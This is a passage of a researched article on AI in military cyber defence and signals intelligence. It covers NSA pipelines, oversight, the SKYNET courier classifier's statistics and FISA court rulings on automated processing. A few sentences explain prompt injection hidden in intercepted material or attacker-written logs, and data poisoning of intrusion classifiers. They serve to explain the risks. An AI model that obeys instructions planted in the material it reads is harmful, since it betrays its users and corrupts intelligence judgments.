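# Military AI for cyber defence and signals intelligence analysis: risks and oversight

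## What AI does in signals intelligence and military cyber defence

Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Military cyber defence means keeping intruders out of the computers and networks that armed forces depend on, and finding and removing those who get in. Both produce far more data than people can read, which is the main reason agencies have turned to artificial intelligence (AI). Mistakes can put an innocent person under suspicion or cut a base off from its own systems. Outsiders seldom hear of these mistakes because most of the work is secret.

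The same organisations often handle both signals intelligence and cyber defence. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the codes that secure sensitive American government networks. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, described the arrangement in a May 2026 lecture, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). Australia and Canada have the same arrangement. The heads of their cyber centres signed a joint warning on the NSA website in June 2026 as officials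 of their national signals agencies. In Israel, the military's Unit 8200 combines interception with cyber operations.

Signals intelligence and cyber defence are also technically alike because both search for rare events. An agency listening for a planned attack is looking for a handful of calls among millions, and a network defender is looking for a handful of hostile logins among millions of ordinary ones. When the base rate (the share of everything searched that is the thing sought) is very low, even an accurate system raises mostly false alarms.

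### One intercepted phone call

The NSA does not publish how its systems fit together, but officials, suppliers and critics have disclosed enough to show roughly how a call moves through them. Suppose two men abroad are talking on mobile phones, and an agency is interested in one of the numbers.

Collection starts with a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or email address that an agency uses to collect or find a person's communications. Software compares passing traffic with a list of selectors and keeps what matches, along with metadata showing who called whom, when and from where. AI can also propose selectors for the list before collection begins. *2024.03.07 ACLU NSA AI FOIA Request* (Rather, 2024), a request for NSA records on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union, raised the selection of targets as one possible use. If a phone number has changed hands since an analyst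 listed it, the agency can collect and analyse the wrong person's calls even if every later step works correctly.

The next step is filtering. A classifier, a program that gives each item a score or a category, identifies the language and estimates how closely the call resembles material that analysts found useful before. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* quotes an NSA researcher, Segal, who wanted software to "zoom in immediately on the most important parts" of the data and leave the interpretation to analysts. Segal also warned of the hype around AI and urged agencies to work out where it would help. A classifier is least reliable on material unlike anything in its training data, such as speech in a rare dialect. Other filters apply legal rules, and the NSA's compliance director, John DeLong, explained in Nextgov's *At NSA, computers sometimes make the policy calls*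 (2012) that some systems deleted Americans' records automatically. A faulty legal filter either keeps a conversation that the agency is not allowed to hold or deletes one that it needed, and analysts are unlikely to notice.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, and machine translation turns that into English. Keast-Butler named translation among GCHQ's current uses of AI. Noise on the line, two people talking at once, slang and family nicknames all cause errors, and the English text doesn't show where the audio was unclear. Even one missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. No agency appears to have published error rates for these tools on intercepted calls, so the following figures are only an illustration. If transcription, translation and summary each preserved the meaning of 95 calls in 100, and their errors were independent, about 86 in 100 would keep their meaning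 through all three steps. Real errors are concentrated in calls with bad lines or rare dialects, so results for some groups of speakers would be much worse than that average.

The call now sits in a database until an analyst finds it with a query, a search of communications already collected. Keyword searches miss people who avoid the keywords. Newer tools can match the meaning of a question instead of its exact words, but how far the NSA relies on them is not public. Officials of Primer, an American AI company, told The Washington Times (2024) that NSA analysts used its platform, which the newspaper said helps with hunting cyberattackers and understanding leaks of classified information. The claim that the NSA uses the platform comes from the company that sells it. One weakness of searching by meaning is that the analyst sees the passages the software ranked highly but not the ones it passed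 over. Queries also pose a privacy risk, because a careless one can pull up the conversations of people the agency never targeted.

A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, writes the summaries. It can also translate, answer questions and write code. Such a model can invent details or report a speaker's "maybe" as a plan. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material so that the model follows them instead of its user's. People who suspect they are under surveillance have good reason to try this. Fortune (2024) reported that American officials considered the technology "young and brittle" for work that involves so much deception. Models have improved a great deal since then, but intelligence agencies still have to deal with deception. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still plans to use the technology. Its deputy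 director, Michael Ellis, said that "AI coworkers" would help analysts draft and edit their judgments without doing the thinking, according to ExecutiveBiz (2026).

Automation is also spreading to the last step, the report, which goes to commanders, ministers or allied services. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Eric Miller of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Department of Defense's intelligence service, said that if AI helps analysts create more products, the agency must also get them out more quickly. By this stage the reader may be several steps removed from the recording. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, does the most harm when nobody has opened the file containing that evidence.

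### One intrusion into a military network

Suppose an attacker steals the password of a supply clerk at an air base and logs in at night. Network sensors record the login, the files the account opens and the machines it contacts. A classifier compares these records with the patterns of normal activity it learned from past data. If an intruder was already in the network when that data was collected, the classifier may have learned to treat the intruder's activity as normal. An intruder who causes this deliberately is using data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly.

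When the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. A low threshold floods staff with alerts about harmless events, such as a clerk working late, while a high one lets the thief through. A system's false positive rate is the share of harmless events (or, in surveillance, innocent people) that it wrongly flags. Staff must also believe the alerts. The NSA's David Hogue said some years ago that "analysts are not going to trust an automated alert" that they cannot trace to its cause, WorkScoop reported. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* reports that Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said no AI in the public or private sector could yet explain its own reasoning. Today's models produce explanations on request, but an explanation that reads well may not describe how the model reached its answer.

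Investigation means working out what the attacker touched. A language model can assemble scattered records into a timeline in minutes. Some of those records contain text the attacker wrote, such as file names and messages, so prompt injection is a danger here too.

Time pressure is greatest when defenders respond to an intrusion. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA and Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, recalled an old rule that gave defenders one minute to recognise an intrusion, 10 minutes to decide what to do and 60 minutes to do it. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reported figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine to others in 2025, down from hours in 2018. At that speed, a defender following the old rule would still be carrying out the response when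 the intruder reached other machines. Nakasone sits on the board of OpenAI, which sells AI, but this comparison does not rely on his judgement.

Speed is the best argument for letting software act by itself, for example by blocking a clerk's account or isolating a machine. GCHQ has drawn up a blueprint for a national defence system that would do this kind of work at "machine speed", although an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) said it was several years from completion. When software acts by itself, however, a false alarm has immediate effects. If a clerk mistypes a password, the software may cut off the system that orders aircraft fuel in the middle of an operation.

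The last step is repair, which means closing the vulnerability (the flaw in software or hardware that the attacker exploited) and searching for others like it. AI is now very good at the search. In Otto (2026), *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, three security specialists, including the former Cyber Command official Morgan Adamski, said that AI finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Hasty fixes also break things. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, blamed a string of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies in November 2026 on patches for flaws found by AI. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), was more cautious about the cause of the outages as a whole, but reported that the director of national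 intelligence attributed an outage at the NSA to such patching.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

The systems in these two stories fall into three groups. Classifiers score data, language models read and write text, and AI agents carry out tasks in many steps by using tools and acting on computers. Most current agents are built around a language model. The harm from a mistake tends to increase from classifiers to language models to agents, because there are fewer chances to catch the mistake before it takes effect.

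A classifier outputs a number or a label. Its owner can test it on examples with known answers, count the errors and adjust the threshold. A wrong score has no effect until someone acts on it, so there is time to ask for more evidence, but a person who treats a high score as proof can still do serious harm.

A language model's mistakes appear in fluent sentences, and there is no threshold to adjust. The only sure check is to go back to the recording or log, which is the work the model was meant to save. Storage is also a problem. Officials worried in 2024 that Americans' personal data might end up embedded in a model, Fortune reported, and removing data from a model is harder than deleting a record from a file.

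An AI agent's mistake can lock an account or delete a file before anyone has reviewed the agent's output, and the agent may base its next several steps on that error. When deciding what to delegate, how easily an action can be undone matters more than how capable the agent is. Intelligence agencies are moving towards agents despite these risks. The DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, said that his agency would build "agents and agents with agents", according to ExecutiveBiz.

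On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The State Department then required the term in all its official communications. It now covers everything from simple spam filters to the most advanced models, so readers of recent US documents cannot tell from the term alone which kind of system is meant.

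### What the NSA has said about its own use

The NSA has made few public statements about its use of AI, and those are general. In 2023 Nakasone, then its director, said that the agency used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission" and looked at cybersecurity differently, according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says*. By 2026 the head of its Cybersecurity Directorate, David Imbordino, was promoting AI. That September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that Imbordino expects AI to speed up the sorting of large amounts of data, including tasks that now take days or weeks.

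In *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd told a House subcommittee in April that the NSA was investing in AI and automation to deliver its insights faster. He mentioned a "rigorous compliance program" for Section 702 but no safeguard specific to AI. Section 702 is the law under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. In 2024 the agency did have a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Vinh Nguyen, who appeared in the NSA podcast *AI and the Future of National Security* (2024).

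At a conference in August 2026, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all the models" on the market, but he did not name the ones it already had. He also promised that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output and how the agency used them, as Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. An arrangement in which a person must approve or check a system's action is called human in the loop.

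Kosiba's promise concerned compliance with the law, and a lawful summary can still be wrong. A summary of the panel by INSA (2026), the intelligence industry association that co-hosted the conference, adds that human judgment remains critical for "validating machine-generated outputs", but it attributes this view to a panel of four agencies. Neither account specifies how many outputs a person checks, or against what. Agencies automate because their staff cannot read everything, and the same staff cannot then triple-check everything. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US watchdog, conceded that growing volumes of data make constant human oversight of every technical process less feasible. It also saw a benefit in automation, which can keep people from seeing private data.

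A proposal by Vinci, discussed in Small Wars Journal (2026), would give humans an even smaller role. AI would collect, process, analyse and distribute intelligence, while senior analysts checked the results much as they now check juniors' work. Official policy has not gone that far. Juniors learn the trade by doing this work, so if AI did it instead, it is hard to see where future senior analysts would come from.

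Everything else known about the NSA's plans comes from unnamed sources. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had introduced a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary", apparently named after the head of the division that leads its AI work. The article, published in Spanish by Infobae as *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), does not describe what the tool does or which data it can access. The NSA gave no comment. Reports that it is trying out Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, also rely on unnamed officials.

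The same goes for the reorganisation. Current and former officials described five new centres, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, each under its own mission director. The centres were to start work in mid-October 2026 and be fully operational by mid-January 2027. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026) also reported the five centres and an October start, so the outline is fairly solid, but the details are less certain. Matishak's sources said that the centres would replace the existing directorates, while the Post found it unclear whether they would replace the directorates or sit above them. One former official told the Post that Rudd had admitted he did not know how the change would work, and would therefore make quick decisions that he could reverse. No one has explained whether the AI centre that supplies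 a faulty tool or the centre whose analysts rely on it will be responsible for it.

### Who oversees the work

Several kinds of overseer have some power over these agencies. Courts approve surveillance procedures. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does this for Section 702, mostly in secret. Legislatures write the laws, approve funding and can let a power lapse. *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, in The Bulwark, reports that Congress let Section 702 lapse on 14 June 2026. Inspectors general investigate from inside the government, while independent commissions such as the PCLOB review whole programmes and publish what they can. Companies that supply AI have recently gained some power too, because they can write limits into their contracts and, in some cases, withdraw the product.

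Secrecy hinders all of these overseers, though not equally. Judges and inspectors with the right clearance can demand documents but may lack the skill to test a model, while engineers and academics who have that skill mostly lack clearance. The public gets very little information. The ACLU of Florida listed four known uses of AI at the NSA: gathering information on foreign governments, processing language, searching networks for threats and monitoring the agency's own analysts. It added, "Unfortunately, that's about all we know." Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, and Lassiter, in *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*, asked for records on the AI tools the NSA uses to analyse large datasets. However, the act lets agencies withhold properly classified records.

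## The NSA's SKYNET program: finding couriers in Pakistani phone records

SKYNET was an NSA project that scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers' phones. Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided telephones and sent messages by courier, so tracking a courier could lead an agency to people who never made a call. The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier, partly through mobile phone calling patterns (The Intercept, 2015).

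Outsiders rarely see an intelligence agency's own error rates for a classifier. The error rates for SKYNET come from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 top-secret slides dated 5 June 2012. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked them, and The Intercept published them in May 2015. The NSA analysts who wrote them had an interest in making their work look good, but they also recorded what had failed and called their results preliminary. A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describes the wider project, a joint effort of five NSA organisations with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners.

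### How SKYNET scored a phone

The NSA acquired call records in bulk from major Pakistani telephone companies. This metadata shows which mast a phone was near and when, so a month of it traces the owner's journeys.

The analysts had a rough outline of one courier route, so they asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also looked for unusual habits, such as only receiving calls, often switching the phone off, or swapping SIM cards and handsets.

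With questions like these, analysts can find only the patterns they have thought to ask about. The courier classifier was meant to find other patterns. The NSA analysts described each phone by 80 features, which are numerical measures of how its owner used it. The slides name only a few of these features, including the number of different masts a phone had used, which was higher for couriers than for typical users. Because the analysts did not trace chains of calls outwards from known suspects, a person could score highly without ever having been in contact with a suspect.

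The NSA's first method averaged the known couriers' features into a typical profile and measured how much each phone's features differed from it. It worked badly, flagging 20% of ordinary phones when the threshold was set to catch half the known couriers. A version using only outgoing activity flagged 43%, close to the 50% that random guessing would have flagged.

They then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. In an invented example, the first question is whether a phone used more than 30 masts in a month and, if so, the second is whether it made fewer than five calls. A lorry driver would meet the first condition and a housebound person the second, but few people would meet both. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so the method builds each tree from a random sample of phones and considers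 random subsets of the features. A phone's score reflects how many of the trees classify it as a courier's.

### Seven known couriers' phones

Training a classifier requires examples with known answers, and the analysts had seven examples of targets. Each was a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card, so the seven may have represented fewer than seven people. The analysts used 100,000 random Pakistani phones as examples of ordinary users and assumed that none belonged to a target.

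To test the forest, they held back each of the seven pairs in turn, trained on the other six and the random phones, and checked how highly the held-back pair scored. They also ran the forest on the whole country's phones and counted how many of the top scorers the NSA had already "tasked", meaning selected for collection.

| Method | False positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Already tasked, top 500 | Already tasked, top 100 |
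|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Average profile, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, seven known pairs | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with extra numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The two low percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on very few phones. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.18% is 180 phones and 0.008% is eight. Chance alone could easily have made that eight a four or a fifteen. The detection rate is even less certain. If a test finds four couriers out of seven, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 90%.

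Patrick Ball, a statistician and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, first objected to the shortage of known cases, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* His harshest criticism was that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records used to train it. The NSA avoided this problem with the couriers, because the analysts held each pair back from training. The slides are less clear about the 100,000 ordinary phones, which appear both as training material and as the test set. If the same phones served both purposes, the actual false positive rate was probably higher than the one reported.

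Ball also told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. The slides give some support to the claim that it was unrepresentative. When the analysts grouped phones by similarity, most of the al-Qaeda phones fell into the same group. If the seven pairs came from one network, using six to find the seventh is easier than finding a courier who works for somebody else. The seven also would not have included a courier careful enough to have escaped notice.

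To get the extra numbers in the last row of the table, the analysts searched a store of intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report without belonging to a courier, and choosing numbers by their travel trains the classifier on what analysts already expected couriers to do. With these numbers added, the false positive rate fell to less than a twentieth of its earlier value. A second measure, which scores how near the top of the ranking the held-back couriers appear, got slightly worse, though with seven test cases that decline could be luck.

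### From error rates to numbers of phones

The analysts ran the classifier on about 55 million phones, which were all the phones they had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. At a false positive rate of 0.18%, it would flag 99,000 phones belonging to innocent users (55,000,000 × 0.0018). At 0.008%, it would flag 4,400. Some commentators estimated about 15,000 by applying the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population, but the classifier scored phones, and some people carry more than one.

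How likely is it that a flagged phone really belongs to a courier? That depends on the base rate, which here means how many of the 55 million phones are couriers' phones:

**Chance that a flagged phone is a courier's = (C × d) ÷ (C × d + (N − C) × f)**

C is the number of couriers' phones, N is the total number of phones, d is the share of couriers' phones that the classifier flags, and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the number of correct flags, and the bottom is the number of all flags.

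Nobody outside the agencies knows C, and the agencies may not know it either. If C were 100, to take an illustrative figure, the classifier would catch half of them, or 50 phones. At the lower error rate it would also flag about 4,400 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged phone belonged to a courier would be 50 ÷ 4,450, or about 1.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed values of C.

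| Couriers' phones (assumed) | Chance at 0.18% | Chance at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 881 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,980 | 1 in 89 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 10 |

Even if couriers used 1,000 of the phones and the NSA used the better classifier, nine in ten flags would be wrong. If couriers used 100 phones, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 1.1 million for half the flags to be correct. A test on 100,000 ordinary phones could not confirm a rate that low, because most samples of that size would contain no false positives.

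These totals describe what the classifier would do at the threshold used in the test, not how many people the NSA treated as suspects. The slides focus on the 500 highest scores. Real couriers should make up a larger share of such a short list, though it also misses more of them.

The better version of the classifier put six tasked phones in its top 100, 46 times the 0.13 expected from random guessing. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, but a tasked phone is not necessarily a courier's. The part of the list that The Intercept could read included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also officers of Pakistan's own spy agency and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The classifier was also trained on numbers taken from intelligence reports, which the NSA was likely to have tasked already. The analysts did not state whether they left those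 numbers out when they counted. If they included them, part of the rise from five to 21 came from phones in the training data.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of a phone flagged by the program. The phone had the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, though not necessarily in the whole country. The slide shows his photograph and his number in a US database of people with suspected links to terrorism. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera.

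Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and the slides contain no evidence that he belonged to one. SKYNET probably did not put him on the watch list, because his watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him.

Zaidan's job is enough to explain his score. He had interviewed bin Laden and covered the wedding of bin Laden's son, and in 2002 a man handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice. A reporter who meets militants and collects their tapes makes many of the same trips as a courier. The classifier's task was to find people who moved like couriers, so in that sense it was arguably right to flag him. But metadata doesn't show why someone made a journey, so identifying him as a member of al-Qaeda would require other evidence. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, said that by this standard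 any journalist who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. Human rights workers who talk to armed groups face the same risk, as presumably do traders who drive the same roads every week.

The example also shows a weakness in how the analysts checked their work. They treated a high score for somebody already under suspicion as evidence that the classifier worked. If the government had listed Zaidan because of his contacts with militants, and the classifier ranked him highly because of the travel those contacts required, then the listing and the score both reflected those contacts, and anyone who treated them as independent evidence would have become more confident in a mistake.

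Suspicion can do harm even if no agency acts on it. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said he feared that somebody might attack him and let America take the blame. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could discourage reporting in Pakistan, where journalists routinely interview the Taliban.

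### Did the scores lead to deaths?

In February 2016 the computer scientist Christian Grothoff and the journalist J. M. Porup argued in Ars Technica, a technology news site, that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people through American drone strikes. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the argument and Ball's description of the NSA's methods as "ridiculously optimistic". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 413 American drone strikes in Pakistan between June 2004 and February 2015, which reportedly killed between 2,438 and 3,942 people, including 416 to 959 civilians.

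The suspicion had some basis, because the United States did use metadata to find people to kill. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." According to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), he immediately added that the government did not do this with "this metadata", apparently meaning Americans' phone records. That qualification does not cover Pakistani records. In *Extraordinary Rendition and the Secret Role of Metadata*, Gallagher (2014) cited a military source who said that targeting by metadata could lead to strikes on the "wrong people", though neither this source nor Hayden was talking about SKYNET.

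Critics of the Ars Technica article correctly replied that nothing in the slides connects a score to a strike. The dates also weaken the larger claim. The Bureau's count begins eight years before the presentation, in which the analysts still called their results preliminary, so the total cannot measure SKYNET's victims. The purpose of the search is another reason to doubt the claim, since a courier is useful because he can be followed, and killing him would make that impossible.

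The second set of slides supports the view that analysts used the scores as leads. It lists "courier machine learning models" as one tool among many, and its closing diagram shows a human evaluating travel reports and setting priorities. But those reports were built from much the same metadata, and the person reading them may have been inclined to trust the ranking. Suspicion could also spread from an innocent man near the top of the ranking to the people he met. The NSA slides published by The Intercept include instructions for analysts to find a traveller's usual meeting places, identify the phones present at the time of a meeting, look for shared contacts, and repeat the procedure with the resulting numbers.

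The documents show that the NSA built the classifier, ran it on tens of millions of phones and looked into the people it ranked highly. They do not establish whether any score contributed to a decision to kill, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used information about the people SKYNET identified.

Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, claiming that SKYNET's analysis had put him on its "kill list", the informal name for people it had approved for killing or capture. The judge let him cite the leaked slides over the government's objection but ruled in 2018 that he had no standing to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that she was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database was also on the kill list. Zaidan had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom an American strike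 had targeted. The government holds any evidence that could have settled the matter.

His fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, got further in court because he had survived five aerial attacks in Syria within three months. A judge later accepted the government's argument that his case would expose state secrets, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. Klehm (2021) reported in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* that an appeals court dismissed the case on that ground in January 2021. Neither court decided whether metadata had put anyone on the list. The NSA did not respond when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used SKYNET or something like it.

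## How a US surveillance court treated automated processing of intercepted messages

SKYNET ranked tens of millions of phones before analysts looked at their owners' names. American law treats such automated sorting differently depending on how an agency obtained the data. Faiza Patel explains in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that no court supervises collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence. Under Section 702, agencies collect data through American companies, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules, normally once a year. In 2023 and 2024 the court considered software that sorts intercepted messages before anyone reads them, and ruled that the sorting was not a query.

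### How an American's messages enter the database

Suppose an NSA analyst wants the emails of an arms dealer in Dubai who uses an American email service. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes the rules. She may target him only to obtain foreign intelligence, and only if she reasonably believes that he is outside the United States and is not a "US person", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and some companies and associations. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications describing the kinds of intelligence they want. The court reviews these together with the agencies' procedures, but the analyst does not need a judge's approval to target him individually.

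In 2023 there were three Section 702 certifications, covering foreign governments, terrorism and weapons proliferation, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023). In 2024 Congress widened the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains. The NSA had almost 350,000 targets in 2025.

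The email company must hand over the dealer's messages. The NSA can also collect messages in transit across the internet's main cables. If the dealer writes to Laura Reed, a hypothetical machine-parts supplier in Ohio, the agency gets her side of the correspondence too. The government calls this "incidental" collection. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects this way.

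Three sets of procedures are supposed to protect people like Reed:

- **Targeting procedures** apply before collection. The analyst must assess where the dealer is and have a specific, factual reason to expect foreign intelligence from him. If she cannot establish his nationality, she may presume that he is foreign. The NSA must stop if he turns out to be an American or in the United States.
- **Minimisation procedures** limit what agencies keep and share. They must delete irrelevant information about Americans, and they usually replace an American's name in reports with a label such as "USP1". Unreviewed material normally has to go after five years, with exceptions.
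- **Querying procedures** govern searches of the stored messages. An analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad and a recorded factual justification.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) may also search for evidence of crime. Since 2024 the law has required its agents to record their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and the Justice Department must audit the searches. An agency that could never have targeted Reed can therefore search for her by name without a warrant, and the main check is the written reason for the search.

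### The 2023 ruling on "processing"

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its definition of "processing" to cover converting data into a readable form and also "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". It defined a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve stored material, and excluded processing from that definition. Software could therefore label every message in a database without anyone having to justify a search.

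The new definition of processing excluded any action that presents information for a person to inspect. It also excluded cases where a machine, without human inspection, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for an investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

The court approved the change on 11 April 2023. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reconstructs its reasoning from the redacted opinion. The court first reasoned that retrieval is the core of any query, and it treated everything from entering the search terms to getting the results as a single act. It then looked at the law's purpose, which is to protect Americans from unreasonable invasions of privacy. In its view, an invasion occurs when somebody's information is divulged or used, so making data searchable with software is not enough.

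The court left open the possibility that automated processing alone could invade privacy. It gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without human involvement. The traveller would be unable to fly even though no official had read her messages, so the court wanted the ordinary rules to cover such actions.

The court also had to decide whether automated processing was "reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches. To do so, it weighed the intrusion against the government's need for intelligence. It found that processing was a small intrusion compared with human review and thought it might also protect privacy. For example, one classified NSA system automatically extracted smaller datasets from a larger one. The smaller datasets were less likely to contain Americans' information, and analysts still had to submit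 a query to see anything in them.

ODNI described processing as work, such as labelling and indexing, that analysts often need done before they can search. That fits tagging a message as Arabic or French, but the NSA's definition also includes actions designed to "identify" information, and it does not distinguish the label "Arabic" from the label "possible smuggler". If SKYNET had run on Section 702 data, its scoring would apparently have counted as processing until someone opened the list. A label like "possible smuggler" helps decide whose messages a person reads next, so "inert" understates its effect. The exemption also has no basis in the wording of Section 702, whose definition of a query does not mention processing.

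### The 2024 ruling on a CIA tool

A year later the CIA had "a new capability", as Judge Anthony Trenga called it in his opinion of 4 April 2024. It was meant "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The system mines and processes Section 702 data as it arrives. To use it, an analyst must switch it on when submitting a query, and it then returns only material related to the query's terms.

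Trenga held that the system's automatic processing was not a query and was lawful. ODNI (2024) summarised the finding more cautiously, saying the CIA was "likely" to implement the tool in a way that met the legal requirements. The CIA's procedures, unlike the NSA's, contained no exemption for processing, but the court applied the same reasoning. Other agencies can therefore rely on the distinction between sorting and searching even if their procedures lack the NSA's wording.

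The descriptions of both agencies' tools are heavily redacted, and nothing public confirms that either uses a language model. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that they do by comparing the CIA tool to a modern search engine. Such an engine uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists as an index. When somebody enters a question, the engine converts it in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. A search for "payment for the shipment" could find a message reading "the money for the boxes has arrived".

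The CIA tool also does its main processing when material arrives and returns results only when queried, so the comparison fits. Older technology, such as a keyword index combined with software that tags names and places, would also fit. According to the note, the use of language models is likely but not known.

### Searching for a name and asking for suggestions

Suppose the database holds 200,000 messages, including Reed's emails to the dealer. One analyst searches for her name. Another asks a language model to summarise the whole collection and suggest people of interest, and the model puts Reed fourth on a list of 20. No published opinion addresses a request like the second, so several entries in this table are inferences from the court's reasoning.

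| Act | Is it a query? | Who must justify it beforehand? | What is logged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst types Reed's name | Yes | The analyst; at the FBI, a supervisor or lawyer must also approve | Her name and the reason for the search |
| Software indexes and labels all 200,000 messages | No | Nobody, message by message | No query record |
| The model shows an analyst a summary and 20 names | Probably, since it retrieves information for a person to inspect | The analyst, for the request as a whole | The request, but not necessarily Reed's name |
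| The analyst asks for Reed's messages only | Yes, if press reports of a secret 2026 ruling are right | The analyst, with the extra approval at the FBI | Her name and a reason, if the system treats this as a new search |
| Software puts Reed on a watch list by itself | Probably, since this is affirmative use | Unclear, because no person started it | Unclear |

The request for "people of interest" might well break the existing rules, because it has no specific factual basis and is extremely broad. An analyst could avoid this problem by asking instead who is helping the dealer evade sanctions. That question has an obvious foreign intelligence purpose, but the results could still include Reed's name.

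The FBI's extra protections apply when an agent uses a search term that identifies an American, and in the second case nobody has entered one. Reed gets those protections only if somebody follows up on the list, and by then an agent already has her name and the model's reason for listing her. If the model misclassified a joke as an offer to smuggle parts, the agent has read a false accusation against her, and no one had to justify looking for it.

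The model also processed the messages of everyone it left off the list. Under the court's reasoning, this did not violate their privacy because nobody saw the results.

### Whether a machine's reading invades privacy

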